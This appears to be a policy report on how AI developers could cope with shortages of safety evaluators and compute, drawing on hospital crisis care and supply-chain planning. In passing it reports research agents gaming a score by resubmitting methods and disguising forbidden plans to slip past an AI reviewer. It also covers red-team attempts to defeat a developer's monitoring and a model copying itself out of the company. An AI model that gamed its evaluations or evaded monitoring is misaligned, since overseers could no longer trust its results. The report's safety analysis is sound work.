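Embedding outside evaluators also depends on employees feeling free to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three people because, it said, they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, a contract that states what staff may tell evaluators would remove some of the doubt about what is allowed. Anthropic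 has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

### One shortage for every developer

Six companies have agreed to work with independent evaluators, and an Illinois law will require audits of large developers from 2028. These companies and developers will mostly rely on the same evaluators. ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, has referred to the evaluator METR's "monopoly on trust".

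METR's published work already shows the overlap. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. Only two people made that attempt, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, but they found several new weaknesses. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, and the six researchers at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that number.

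Suppose an evaluator can serve two developers at a time, and each of six developers needs it in one month out of three. If their needs were independent, more than two would need it in 32 percent of months. A developer that relied on that evaluator as its backup would often find it busy.

The true figure could well be higher because the developers' needs aren't independent. Companies rush out models in response to one another, as OpenAI did when Altman declared his "code red". A serious incident also creates urgent work for the same few testers. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, at a time when other developers had reason to want their own systems checked.

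A developer can pay a commercial tester to reserve time for it, but this only moves the shortage to a competitor unless the tester hires more people. Training testers would be a better use of the money. A developer could pay an evaluator to take on five junior researchers now, on the condition that the developer doesn't choose their projects or approve their findings. They would be of little use this month but might be able to run a bottleneck test by next year.

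### AI agents as alignment researchers

The number of AI systems can grow much faster than the number of testers. The best evidence that AI systems can do useful safety work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and privacy violations.

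For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them out. They had up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method could train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The agents tried to improve the model on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

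share of gap closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 40 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 27 percent. This meant the agents couldn't succeed by correcting only the easiest version of a problem. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were disqualified.

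The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

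The contest favored the agents, which could try a method, see its score and adjust it, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by two points, the top-scoring one would look about five points better than it was. The tests on new benchmarks and larger models are stronger evidence than the agents' win over the researchers.

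Another experiment is closer to what a frontier developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit for the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to improve its solutions, so the score probably overstates how well they work.

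### Judging what is worth doing

Agents did much worse when there was no score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for safety research from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, four per question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

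The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher 60 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance from the scores of other researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion, which agreed with the researcher's preference 77 percent of the time. Some models also changed their preferences considerably when the proposals appeared in the opposite order.

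Every other model scored lower, down to about 41 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best at general agent tasks. With only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50 percent is probably due to random variation.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their scores and the models could not. This matters because the researchers' own agreement was only 53 percent before they talked. One of the paper's authors accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. This makes little difference to a developer, whose staff can also discuss their scores. A more basic limit is that the test measures agreement with experts' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

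*IdeaTaste*, from November 2026, partly gets around that limit by comparing AI proposals with research that people later published. Six models read papers published through 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. In blind reviews, experts rated the proposals below real 2026 papers, with the largest gap on likelihood of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than good ones that people had missed.

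AI systems can exercise some of the judgement that research requires, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) show in *TasteVal*. They gave models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems and let them choose experiments, which a separate AI coder carried out. Choosing a good experiment takes judgement, but in this study everyone soon saw a score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the results of the best human attempts with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

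It matters more whether somebody can quickly find out that a judgement was wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Its main concern is fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a large collection of imperfect tests implies about a model's safety. On such tasks, training an AI to satisfy human reviewers could teach it to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

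Applied to a shortage of testers, the distinction suggests roughly this division of work:

| Work | How someone can check it | Who could do it in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting failed runs into crashes, refusals and real failures | Reread a sample | AI, with spot checks |
| Repairing and rerunning existing tests | Try them on a model with known results | AI, with spot checks |
| Looking for ways around a safeguard | Repeat any attack that works | AI and people |
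| Choosing which new dangers to look for | Perhaps only after something goes wrong | People, with AI suggestions |
| Deciding whether the evidence supports a release | Perhaps only after release | People |

An AI agent that sorted failed runs would free engineers, who are among the scarcest people on an evaluation team. Someone could check 60 of its decisions in an afternoon, and if all were correct, the 3/n rule would put its error rate below about 5 percent. Agents could also look for attacks on a safeguard. An attack that works is easy to confirm, but if an agent finds none, the developer still doesn't know whether a skilled person would.

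Outside judgement has been most useful for the last row. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects, among other things, that a survey of how people used the model was too small and its questions too coarse. No benchmark score would have revealed these problems, and an agent trained to produce convincing reports might have had little reason to point them out.

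### Whether AI testers use up the compute

If compute has run short, agents that test models could make the shortage worse. But the agents in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour each, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each would take 75 hours on one GPU, not counting evaluation. Both amounts are negligible for a frontier developer.

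Better choices of experiment can also save compute. Suppose an expert would use 40 GPU-hours to get a result and an agent is m times as efficient. The saving is:

GPU-hours saved = 40 × (1 − 1/m)

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that m is 2.3 for Opus 5.5, which saves about 23 GPU-hours. At 1.15, the lower end of their uncertainty range, the saving is only about five GPU-hours. Their compute limit didn't include what the agent used for its own thinking, so a developer would have to subtract that from the saving. On small experiments, the agent could easily use more compute than it saved.

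The objection is stronger for work on frontier models. Studying failures that appear only after a model has worked for days takes many long runs, and those runs use the same chips as the developer's other work. Chen and colleagues expect automated safety research to slow for this reason, perhaps while capability research continues to get quick results. Agents are therefore a good remedy for a shortage of people only when chips are available.

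### Whether they share the tested model's faults

An AI tester may have the same blind spots as the model it tests, especially if both come from one developer. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to propose methods, check the code and confirm suspected cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the detected cases became a reported method. But if Opus 4.8 consistently overlooked some kind of cheating, this arrangement might not have revealed it.

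The extent of the problem depends on how often two reviewers miss the same faults. If each misses a fraction p, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the fraction that both miss is:

missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Two independent reviewers that each miss 10 percent of faults would together miss 1 percent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss 5.5 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI research agents to be more correlated than people's, because the agents share training data and often the same weights. If so, a hundred more copies of one model would mostly agree with each other and add little safety.

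Agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think of. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human tester would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer who looked only at the results might miss it.

A developer can reduce the overlap in what two AI reviewers miss by using a rival's model as the second, although it would have to do so without exposing its own secrets. The two models may still have learned from much of the same data, so the developer should measure the overlap before relying on them, for example by hiding 100 known faults in old test records and counting how many both miss. If both miss six, a third AI reviewer of the same kind might find few of those, so the developer should have a person reread the records instead.

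## What public-health crisis planning offers and where it fails

When neither outside testers nor AI agents can fill the gap, a developer must decide which of its usual standards to relax. American hospitals have had national guidance on a similar decision since 2009, when officials feared that an influenza pandemic would bring in more patients than hospitals could treat. COVID-19 later strained the resulting plans, and researchers have studied how well they worked.

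### Crisis standards of care

Guidance from the Institute of Medicine (2009), which advised the US government on health, describes three levels of care. In conventional care, a hospital uses its ordinary rooms, staff and supplies. In contingency care, it uses different ones, but patients still get functionally equivalent treatment, as when a doctor substitutes one painkiller for another. In crisis care, the hospital can no longer meet its usual standard, so it does the best it can for its patients as a group, and some face a greater risk of harm as a result.

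At the conventional level, for example, staff stop giving oxygen once a patient's blood oxygen rises above 95 percent. At the contingency level, they give it only to patients below 90 percent, and in a crisis only to those whose breathing is failing. The Institute of Medicine wants hospitals to substitute, conserve, adapt and reuse resources before they take any from one patient to give to another.

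An explosion that a large trauma centre handles routinely could push a small rural hospital into crisis care. Crisis care may also be brief. After a 2003 nightclub fire in Rhode Island, staff ventilated patients by hand in hallways until aircraft could take them to burn centres.

Hospitals need a way to tell which level they are at. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013), a later toolkit for planners, defines an indicator as a measurement that warns of a change in demand or supply, and a trigger as a point at which the hospital has to change how it works. The 2009 report suggests possible indicators, such as fewer than 5 percent of beds being free, emergency waits of more than 12 hours, or more than 10 percent of staff being ill.

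The report's committee found no evidence that any particular indicator predicts when a hospital needs to act, and it offered these numbers only as examples. Some experts at its workshop thought a single hospital turning ambulances away should count as a warning, but others replied that several hospitals in their area did so routinely. The committee still advised against waiting for proof that care had worsened, because a hospital that notices a shortage early can often bring in supplies or transfer patients.

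The toolkit recommends settling all this beforehand because people decide badly when they are stressed, uncertain and short of time. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* found that people's rationing choices often contradict their stated preferences, which is another reason to decide beforehand.

A state government formally declares that crisis standards are in force, which can give doctors and nurses some legal protection. A triage team then decides who gets the scarce treatment, so that the doctor at the bedside doesn't have to. The hospital aims throughout to return to conventional care as quickly as possible. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine expanded the guidance and asked states to consult the public, rehearse their plans and revise them after drills and real emergencies.

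### Masks as an example

The three levels are easiest to follow in *Strategies for Conserving the Supply of N95® Filtering Facepiece Respirators*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the close-fitting masks that protect health workers from airborne disease.

| Practice | Conventional | Contingency | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a mask | A new one for each patient | One for several patients, if the worker doesn't take it off | The worker can take it off and reuse it, usually up to five times in total |
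| Fit testing | Every year | Hospitals may suspend the annual test | As for contingency |
| Masks past their shelf life | Not used | Training and fit tests | Patient care, except surgery |
| Who gets an N95 | Staff who need one | Staff who need protection, before those who would wear one only to protect others | Staff with the highest exposure, while others may have to wear medical masks |
| Substitutes | Other approved respirators, including reusable ones | N95s without the extra features of surgical models | Masks approved under similar foreign standards |

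The contingency measures save masks without giving up much protection. For example, a hospital that suspends annual fit tests still has to test each worker once with the same model and size, and workers still check the seal every time they put a mask on. The crisis measures are less certain to protect workers. Many expired masks from stockpiles still filtered air as well as the standard requires, but the tests did not cover resistance to fluids or fire.

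Hospitals need a regulator's permission for some of these steps. They can use expired masks with patients, for example, only if the Food and Drug Administration authorises it or the workplace safety regulator decides not to enforce its usual rule.

The exceptional measures also ended. CDC (2020) had published an early version of the guidance by the end of February 2020. Fifteen months later, in its *Summary for Healthcare Facilities* (2021), CDC announced that supplies had increased significantly and told hospitals to stop using crisis strategies and promptly resume conventional practice. Because an outside authority had decided that the shortage was over, managers who had got used to buying fewer masks couldn't easily keep doing so.

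### How the plans performed in the pandemic

Hospitals often prepared for one shortage and then faced a different one. For *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (2020), Butler, Wong and colleagues interviewed 61 clinicians in 15 states during April and May 2020. Hospitals had planned mainly for shortages of ventilators and intensive care beds, but some clinicians found that nurses or dialysis equipment ran short first. One asked whether there was any plan for rationing dialysis if the rest of the system hadn't declared an emergency.

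Doctors therefore rationed informally. One in the Northeast described giving very ill patients only two hours of dialysis so that others could have a turn, and said, "Everybody gets a little bit of bad care." A doctor at another hospital appealed for dialysis supplies on Twitter.

Official crisis declarations didn't help much when they came. Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, interviewed 23 clinicians in California, Idaho, Minnesota and Texas between December 2020 and December 2021. Several believed they had been working in crisis conditions long before anyone declared a crisis. An Idaho clinician said that the hospital never activated its triage committee, so a free bed went to whoever had asked first or phoned at the right moment. Another clinician had helped write guidelines meant to share out the distress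 of rationing, but ended up making rationing decisions alone.

Both studies recruited people partly through colleagues, and most interviewees were doctors. The studies are good evidence of how the plans broke down in particular hospitals, but they can't show how many American hospitals activated a plan.

The scores that hospitals would have used to allocate ventilators also had problems. Most plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, cite a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used SOFA. Its designers meant it to describe a patient's complications, not to predict death.

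Researchers judge such a score by how often it rates a patient who died as sicker than one who survived. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Sherak and colleagues found that SOFA reached 0.68 among 2,648 COVID-19 patients in five hospitals, while age alone reached 0.80. Among 75,601 intensive care patients from before the pandemic, SOFA reached 0.74 and age reached 0.63. SOFA had worked fairly well on familiar diseases but did worse on a new one.

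Many plans took a SOFA score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. In the COVID-19 group, only 33 percent of patients at or above that score died. A hospital that refused to treat them would have turned away patients even though about two-thirds of them survived with treatment.

Other studies differ on how bad the score was. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports 0.88 for 320 COVID-19 patients at one hospital. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* cites a study that found only 0.59 for scores taken in the two days before patients went on a ventilator, which is when a triage team would need them. Repeated measurement may help, but a team deciding whom to admit doesn't yet have repeated scores. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, the first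 score reached 0.57 and the average over a patient's stay reached 0.77.

An imperfect scoring system can be better than none. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) studied 498 intensive care patients in six Boston-area hospitals. Staff had scored the patients in spring 2020 in case ventilators ran out, but the hospitals added enough beds and ventilators to avoid rationing. The system, which combined the SOFA organ-failure score with a judgement of long-term health, reached 0.79.

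Riviello and colleagues then simulated a shortage among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone denied one would die. When the hospital was 30 ventilators short, rationing by score caused 8 extra deaths and a lottery caused 23. When it was 140 short, the score caused 76 and the lottery 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The score was most useful when the hospital had to turn away only a few of its sickest patients.

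The same scores would have put 15.2 percent of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1 percent of everyone else. This difference rests on 12 Black patients and was barely statistically significant. The score predicted death about equally well for Black and White patients, so the difference probably arose because Black patients arrived sicker. An accurate rule can therefore still place more of the burden on people who were already worse off.

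The score can also be biased. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined records of 95,549 patients from before the pandemic and found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death. Under one widely copied plan, 2.7 percent of Black patients in the top priority group died, compared with 3.8 percent of White patients, which suggests that some Black patients in lower groups should have been in the top group. This may be partly because SOFA uses a kidney measurement that tends to be higher in Black people than in others whose kidneys work equally well.

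Some studies found no disparity. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found no significant link between race or ethnicity and priority in 1,127 patients at two hospitals, and Sherak and colleagues found that SOFA was about equally accurate for Black and White COVID-19 patients. The studies that did find a disparity estimated what the plans would have done, because the Boston hospitals never rationed by score and Miller's patients fell ill years before the plans existed.

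### What developers can borrow

Two recent papers apply emergency planning to AI developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) shows that capability thresholds and planned safeguards fit the first two phases, preparation and early warning, of an emergency system that China has also used for public health incidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on pandemic preparedness and nuclear safety to argue that developers, cloud providers and governments should work out in advance how they would respond to a disaster. Both papers are mainly about emergencies that AI might cause. The comparison between rationing in hospitals and a shortage of testers is this report's own.

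In a hypothetical version for a developer, the three levels could look like this:

| Level | Share of planned tester hours available | What changes | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | At least 90% | Nothing | None |
| Contingency | 60% to just under 90% | Trained staff from other teams help, AI agents sort failed runs and testers stop repetitions early | None, if the shortened tests gave the same answer as the full ones on an earlier model |
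| Crisis | Less than 60% | The developer drops some tests | The developer delays or restricts the model |

Functional equivalence is probably the most useful idea to borrow. To apply it, a developer must separate savings that leave the answer intact from savings that only look harmless. Stopping repetitions early can pass this check, but cutting the token budget usually can't, because the model may look less capable than it is. Cutting the budget would therefore count as a crisis measure even if it saved only a little compute.

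These triggers need the same caution as the hospital triggers. The percentages in the table are invented, but a developer could replace them by finding the staffing level at which tests began to slip in its last ten releases. It should also count each kind of specialist separately, because a company could have 95 percent of its tester hours but no virologist, just as some hospitals had ventilators but no dialysis.

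Hospitals separate the people who ration care from the people who provide it, partly to spare doctors the decision and partly to make it fair. A developer has another reason to separate these roles, because some of its managers gain from an early release. Testers shouldn't have to choose between their own work and a colleague's, and product managers shouldn't make these decisions. But the separation can fail if the deciding group knows too little. One doctor in the 2020 interviews doubted that a triage officer could judge how sick patients were without seeing them or their records. The group that decides on tests should therefore include someone who has read the latest results.

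A triage committee also has to meet to be of any use. In their 2023 paper, Butler and colleagues concluded that plans to protect frontline staff from having to make rationing decisions may be unworkable. A developer could test its own plan with little effort by running a drill during a minor update. It would tell the committee that half of the biology team is unavailable and see whether a written decision arrives within a day. If the testers have quietly rearranged the work themselves by then, the plan needs changing.

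Public justification was useful in Massachusetts. The state published its rationing guidelines on 7 April 2020 and revised them on 20 April, after critics objected that counting existing illnesses against patients would disadvantage minorities and disabled people. Riviello and colleagues found no significant racial difference in the scores for existing illnesses alone, so the critics may have objected to the wrong part of the formula, but they made the state consider which patients the guidelines would disadvantage. One of the clinicians interviewed in 2020 said that a hospital system elsewhere never shared its triage protocol with the medical staff as a whole.

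A developer that published its order of cuts would get similar objections while it could still act on them. If it planned to drop safety tests in less widely spoken languages first, speakers of those languages might reasonably ask why they should be the ones to use a model nobody had safety-tested in their language. The developer could keep the test questions secret and still publish which kinds of test it would drop.

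### Where the comparison fails

A hospital can't choose when patients fall ill. If it has 100 beds and 130 patients need one, it can't postpone 30 of those cases until next month. The Institute of Medicine therefore calls crisis care "a forced choice, based on the emerging situation", and justifies lower standards by arguing that refusing to adapt would lead to more deaths.

A developer largely chooses when to train a model and when to release it, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they delayed models in 2026. If it has three models ready and enough testers for two, it can release two and hold the third. Users still have the previous model. They may lose something by waiting, especially if the new model is good at medicine or at repairing software, but few of them are in as much danger as a patient who can't breathe.

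The difference between a hospital's shortage and an AI developer's is partly one of degree. A hospital that employs few nurses in ordinary years to save money makes a later crisis more likely. Developers also face real pressure from competitors, but losing customers to a rival is a much weaker reason to lower a safety standard than saving patients already in the hospital. The argument that justifies crisis care therefore supports delaying an ordinary release.

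In public health, states declare crisis standards, and federal agencies have to permit some of the measures for masks. No outside body has that role when an AI developer is short of testers. If a company could declare its own shortage and then test less without restricting the model, it would gain from being short-staffed.

The choices are also less alike than they seem. Suppose one patient has a 70 percent chance of surviving with a ventilator and 10 percent without, while another has 30 percent with it and 5 percent without. Giving the only ventilator to the first patient raises that patient's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, while giving it to the second raises theirs by 25. The estimates may be poor, as they were with SOFA, but the doctors know who the two patients are and roughly what each stands to lose.

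When a developer skips a biology test, it loses evidence about the probability it most needs to estimate. The danger could be negligible or enormous, and the people who would be harmed don't know that anyone has made a choice about them. Patients competing for a ventilator all need it, whereas skipping a test mainly benefits the company and its customers and puts much of the risk on everyone else. A developer that skips a test to launch on time also can't claim, as doctors who ration well can, that it saved as many people as it could.

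Hospitals can also correct their mistakes by counting outcomes. About 450 of the patients in Sherak and colleagues' COVID-19 group died within a few months, enough to show that age predicted death better than the official score did. But the study appeared in 2024, four years after the patients fell ill, so such lessons may come too late to help in the same emergency.

A catastrophic failure of an AI model might give no such opportunity. If developers released 60 frontier models a year and each had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the average wait for the first one would be more than three years. Until then, developers could skip the crucial test every time without a catastrophe. Mengesha argues that growing severity and shorter response times make learning by doing undesirable or infeasible for AI. That seems too strong for smaller incidents, since OpenAI extended its monitoring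 after the Hugging Face breach, but it is right about failures that come without warning.

The duty to return to normal is also harder to apply to frontier AI safety work. CDC could tell hospitals to resume conventional practice because mask supplies had recovered and a mask still did the same job. Frontier models keep getting more capable and take longer to test. A developer that returned to last year's staffing might still have too few testers, so its condition for resuming normal practice should be that it can finish the tests its current model needs.

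### Demand that a developer can't choose

Defenders of the hospital comparison can reply that developers face some emergencies whose timing they don't control. Someone may steal a model, a deployed model may cause an accident, or a researcher may discover that a model released months ago can do something dangerous. All of these require skilled testers immediately.

The law sets some deadlines for reporting incidents. As Zhang and colleagues describe, California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European *Code of Practice* gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers can't choose when these incidents happen, so a deadline may fall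 while they are preparing a launch.

If a model's weights are stolen, the developer may also need to run tests it had sensibly dropped. It might have skipped a detailed test of biological ability, for example, because its filters would be in place whatever the result. Thieves can run the model without those filters, so the developer now needs to know how dangerous the unfiltered model is. The same problem arises when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall them. A developer that runs the model on its own computers and still controls the weights has an easier option, because it can restrict or withdraw the model while testers investigate.

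Mengesha points out that current frameworks lack explicit triggers and responses for some cases, such as a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself further. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. An organisation could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The registry would reveal gaps early, for instance if a developer was counting on a cloud provider to shut down a stolen model but the provider's plan didn't mention it.

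The reply holds for these emergencies but not for ordinary releases. Suppose a developer has ten evaluators and has assigned eight of them to a new model when thieves copy an older one. The investigation needs six people for three weeks. Only the investigation is urgent, so instead of spreading its staff thinly over both jobs, as a hospital would have to, the developer should give the investigation its six people and postpone the launch by three weeks.

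The investigators could reasonably start with a rough 48-hour test, because governments and possible victims need some answer and waiting for a better one could lead to deaths. That test would not be good enough for releasing the new model, since the developer can wait for the full test.

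## What supply management offers and where it fails

Crisis standards of care apply once a hospital is short of resources. Manufacturers put more of their planning into preventing shortages, so that losing a supplier doesn't stop production. They keep reserves, line up second suppliers and approve substitute parts. To decide where these precautions are worth paying for, some compare how long a lost supplier would take to recover with how long the factory could run without it.

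### Recovery time and survival time

The 2011 floods in Thailand disrupted a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes the model they then built with Ford. The model removes each supplier site in turn and calculates how much Ford would lose even if it responded as well as possible, for example by moving stock between plants. Ford can start without estimating how likely a flood or fire is, because the loss often depends on how long the outage lasts and not on what caused it.

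The time to recover is how long a lost site takes to return to full function. The time to survive is the longest the company can carry on after losing the site without any loss of performance. A company can also recover by using another site. If another plant can make up the lost volume by adding a second shift, the time to recover is how long that takes, as SCDigest explains. Toyota set out to reduce its time to recover to two weeks throughout its supply chain.

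Of the 4,534 sites that Ford examined, 2,773 could fail without affecting production, while 408 would cause very large losses. The size of the loss did not correlate with how much Ford spent at the site. One of the parts that could cause such losses was a low-cost sensor that the purchasing staff had paid little attention to.

These results are calculations, and several of the paper's authors worked for Ford. A better test came in February 2020, when Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the same measures to forecast that factories in the United States and Europe would start shutting down in mid-March for lack of parts. Widespread shutdowns followed in the week of 16 March, according to *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) from Purdue University, which now employs Simchi-Levi. Lockdowns were beginning in the same weeks, so missing parts may not explain every closure.

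An evaluation team could use the method with little more than a spreadsheet. Suppose a team loses the secure cluster on which it runs its hacking tests, and needs 20 working days to rebuild and check it. In the meantime the team can spend six days reading the records of finished runs and doing tests that need no isolation. The schedule also has four spare days. The team can therefore survive for ten days, and the release slips by the rest:

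delay = time to recover − time to survive = 20 − 10 = 10 days

If the repair takes 40 days, the delay is 30 days, so doubling the repair time triples the delay. This matters because people tend to be optimistic about how long repairs take. Simchi-Levi and colleagues introduced the time to survive partly because suppliers may underestimate how long they need to recover. Ford can use short survival times to identify which suppliers to question closely. Four weeks after OpenAI shut down its container service in July 2026, some workloads were still waiting for stricter environments.

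The same calculation works for anything else the team could lose. The figures here are invented, in working days.

| What the team loses | Time to recover | Time to survive | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of its ordinary compute | 3 | 5 | None |
| The secure cluster | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The only engineer who can reset the test network | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| The only virologist | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The engineer probably costs far less than the cluster, much as Ford's sensor cost far less than an engine, but losing the engineer causes almost three times the delay. Training a colleague to reset the network might take a week.

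Before relying on this comparison, a developer has to count a dropped test as a loss of performance. A factory without parts visibly stops making cars, but an evaluation team without a cluster can still write a report by testing less. If dropped tests didn't count, every survival time in the table would be infinite. Live monitoring, by contrast, has a survival time close to zero, because an agent that can run code may do damage in the first hour that nobody is watching it. The agent should therefore stop when its monitoring stops.

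### Second suppliers and substitutes

A second secure cluster that could take over within five days would eliminate the delay in the example, because the team can manage for ten days without the first. But the second cluster has to differ in design. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI restricted code execution across its research clusters, and a spare cluster of the same design would presumably have been restricted too.

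Simchi-Levi and colleagues found that second suppliers are hardest to get for cheap parts whose shortage would stop production. Ford spends too little on such parts to demand a second site, and a few manufacturers often dominate the market. The researchers suggest redesigning products around standard components. Similarly, an AI developer can write its test software to run on more than one company's machines. It has fewer options with outside testers, since its rivals depend on the same few groups.

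Using two suppliers also doesn't guarantee a backup. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reportedly combined capacity from at least two cloud providers because neither had enough of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Losing either provider would have left Moonshot without enough capacity, and both depended on the same chips.

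Substitution works much better for hardware than for evaluations. A developer that wants to move an evaluation to another kind of chip can run the same tasks on both and compare the results. It has to do this early because the software may need rewriting. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects 2027 to show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to leading Western performance, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Evaluation is less demanding than training because it mostly involves running a finished model, so a safety team could perhaps switch to such chips sooner than a training team.

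A car maker can check a substitute bolt against a specification, but nobody has a specification for checking a shorter test of whether a model can help build a weapon. The developer can compare the short test with the long one on its last five models. Even if the results matched on all five, they could differ on the sixth, because newer models gain more from the large token budgets that the short test leaves out.

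### How much compute to reserve

Unused chip time can't be stored for later the way steel can. Operations researchers call the decision of how much to reserve a newsvendor problem, after a vendor who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, but a vendor who buys too few loses sales.

The rule follows from asking whether to add one more unit to the reserve. Let Cu be the cost of a missing unit and Co the cost of an idle one. If demand exceeds the reserve, the extra unit saves Cu. If it doesn't, the unit sits idle and costs Co. With F as the probability that the reserve is sufficient, adding units pays until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

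Cu × (1 − F) = Co × F

F = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

In a worked example, the evaluations for a release need 100 units of compute on average. Demand follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of 30, so about two-thirds of releases need between 70 and 130 units. A missing unit costs 9 and an idle one costs 1. F is then 9 ÷ 10, or 90 percent. On a normal curve that point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean:

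reserve = 100 + 1.28 × 30 ≈ 138 units

A manager who reserved the average amount would run short at half of all releases. The expected combined cost of shortages and idle machines would be about 120, compared with 53 for a reserve of 138. In experiments on the newsvendor problem, people tend to order too close to average demand and to whatever the last period required.

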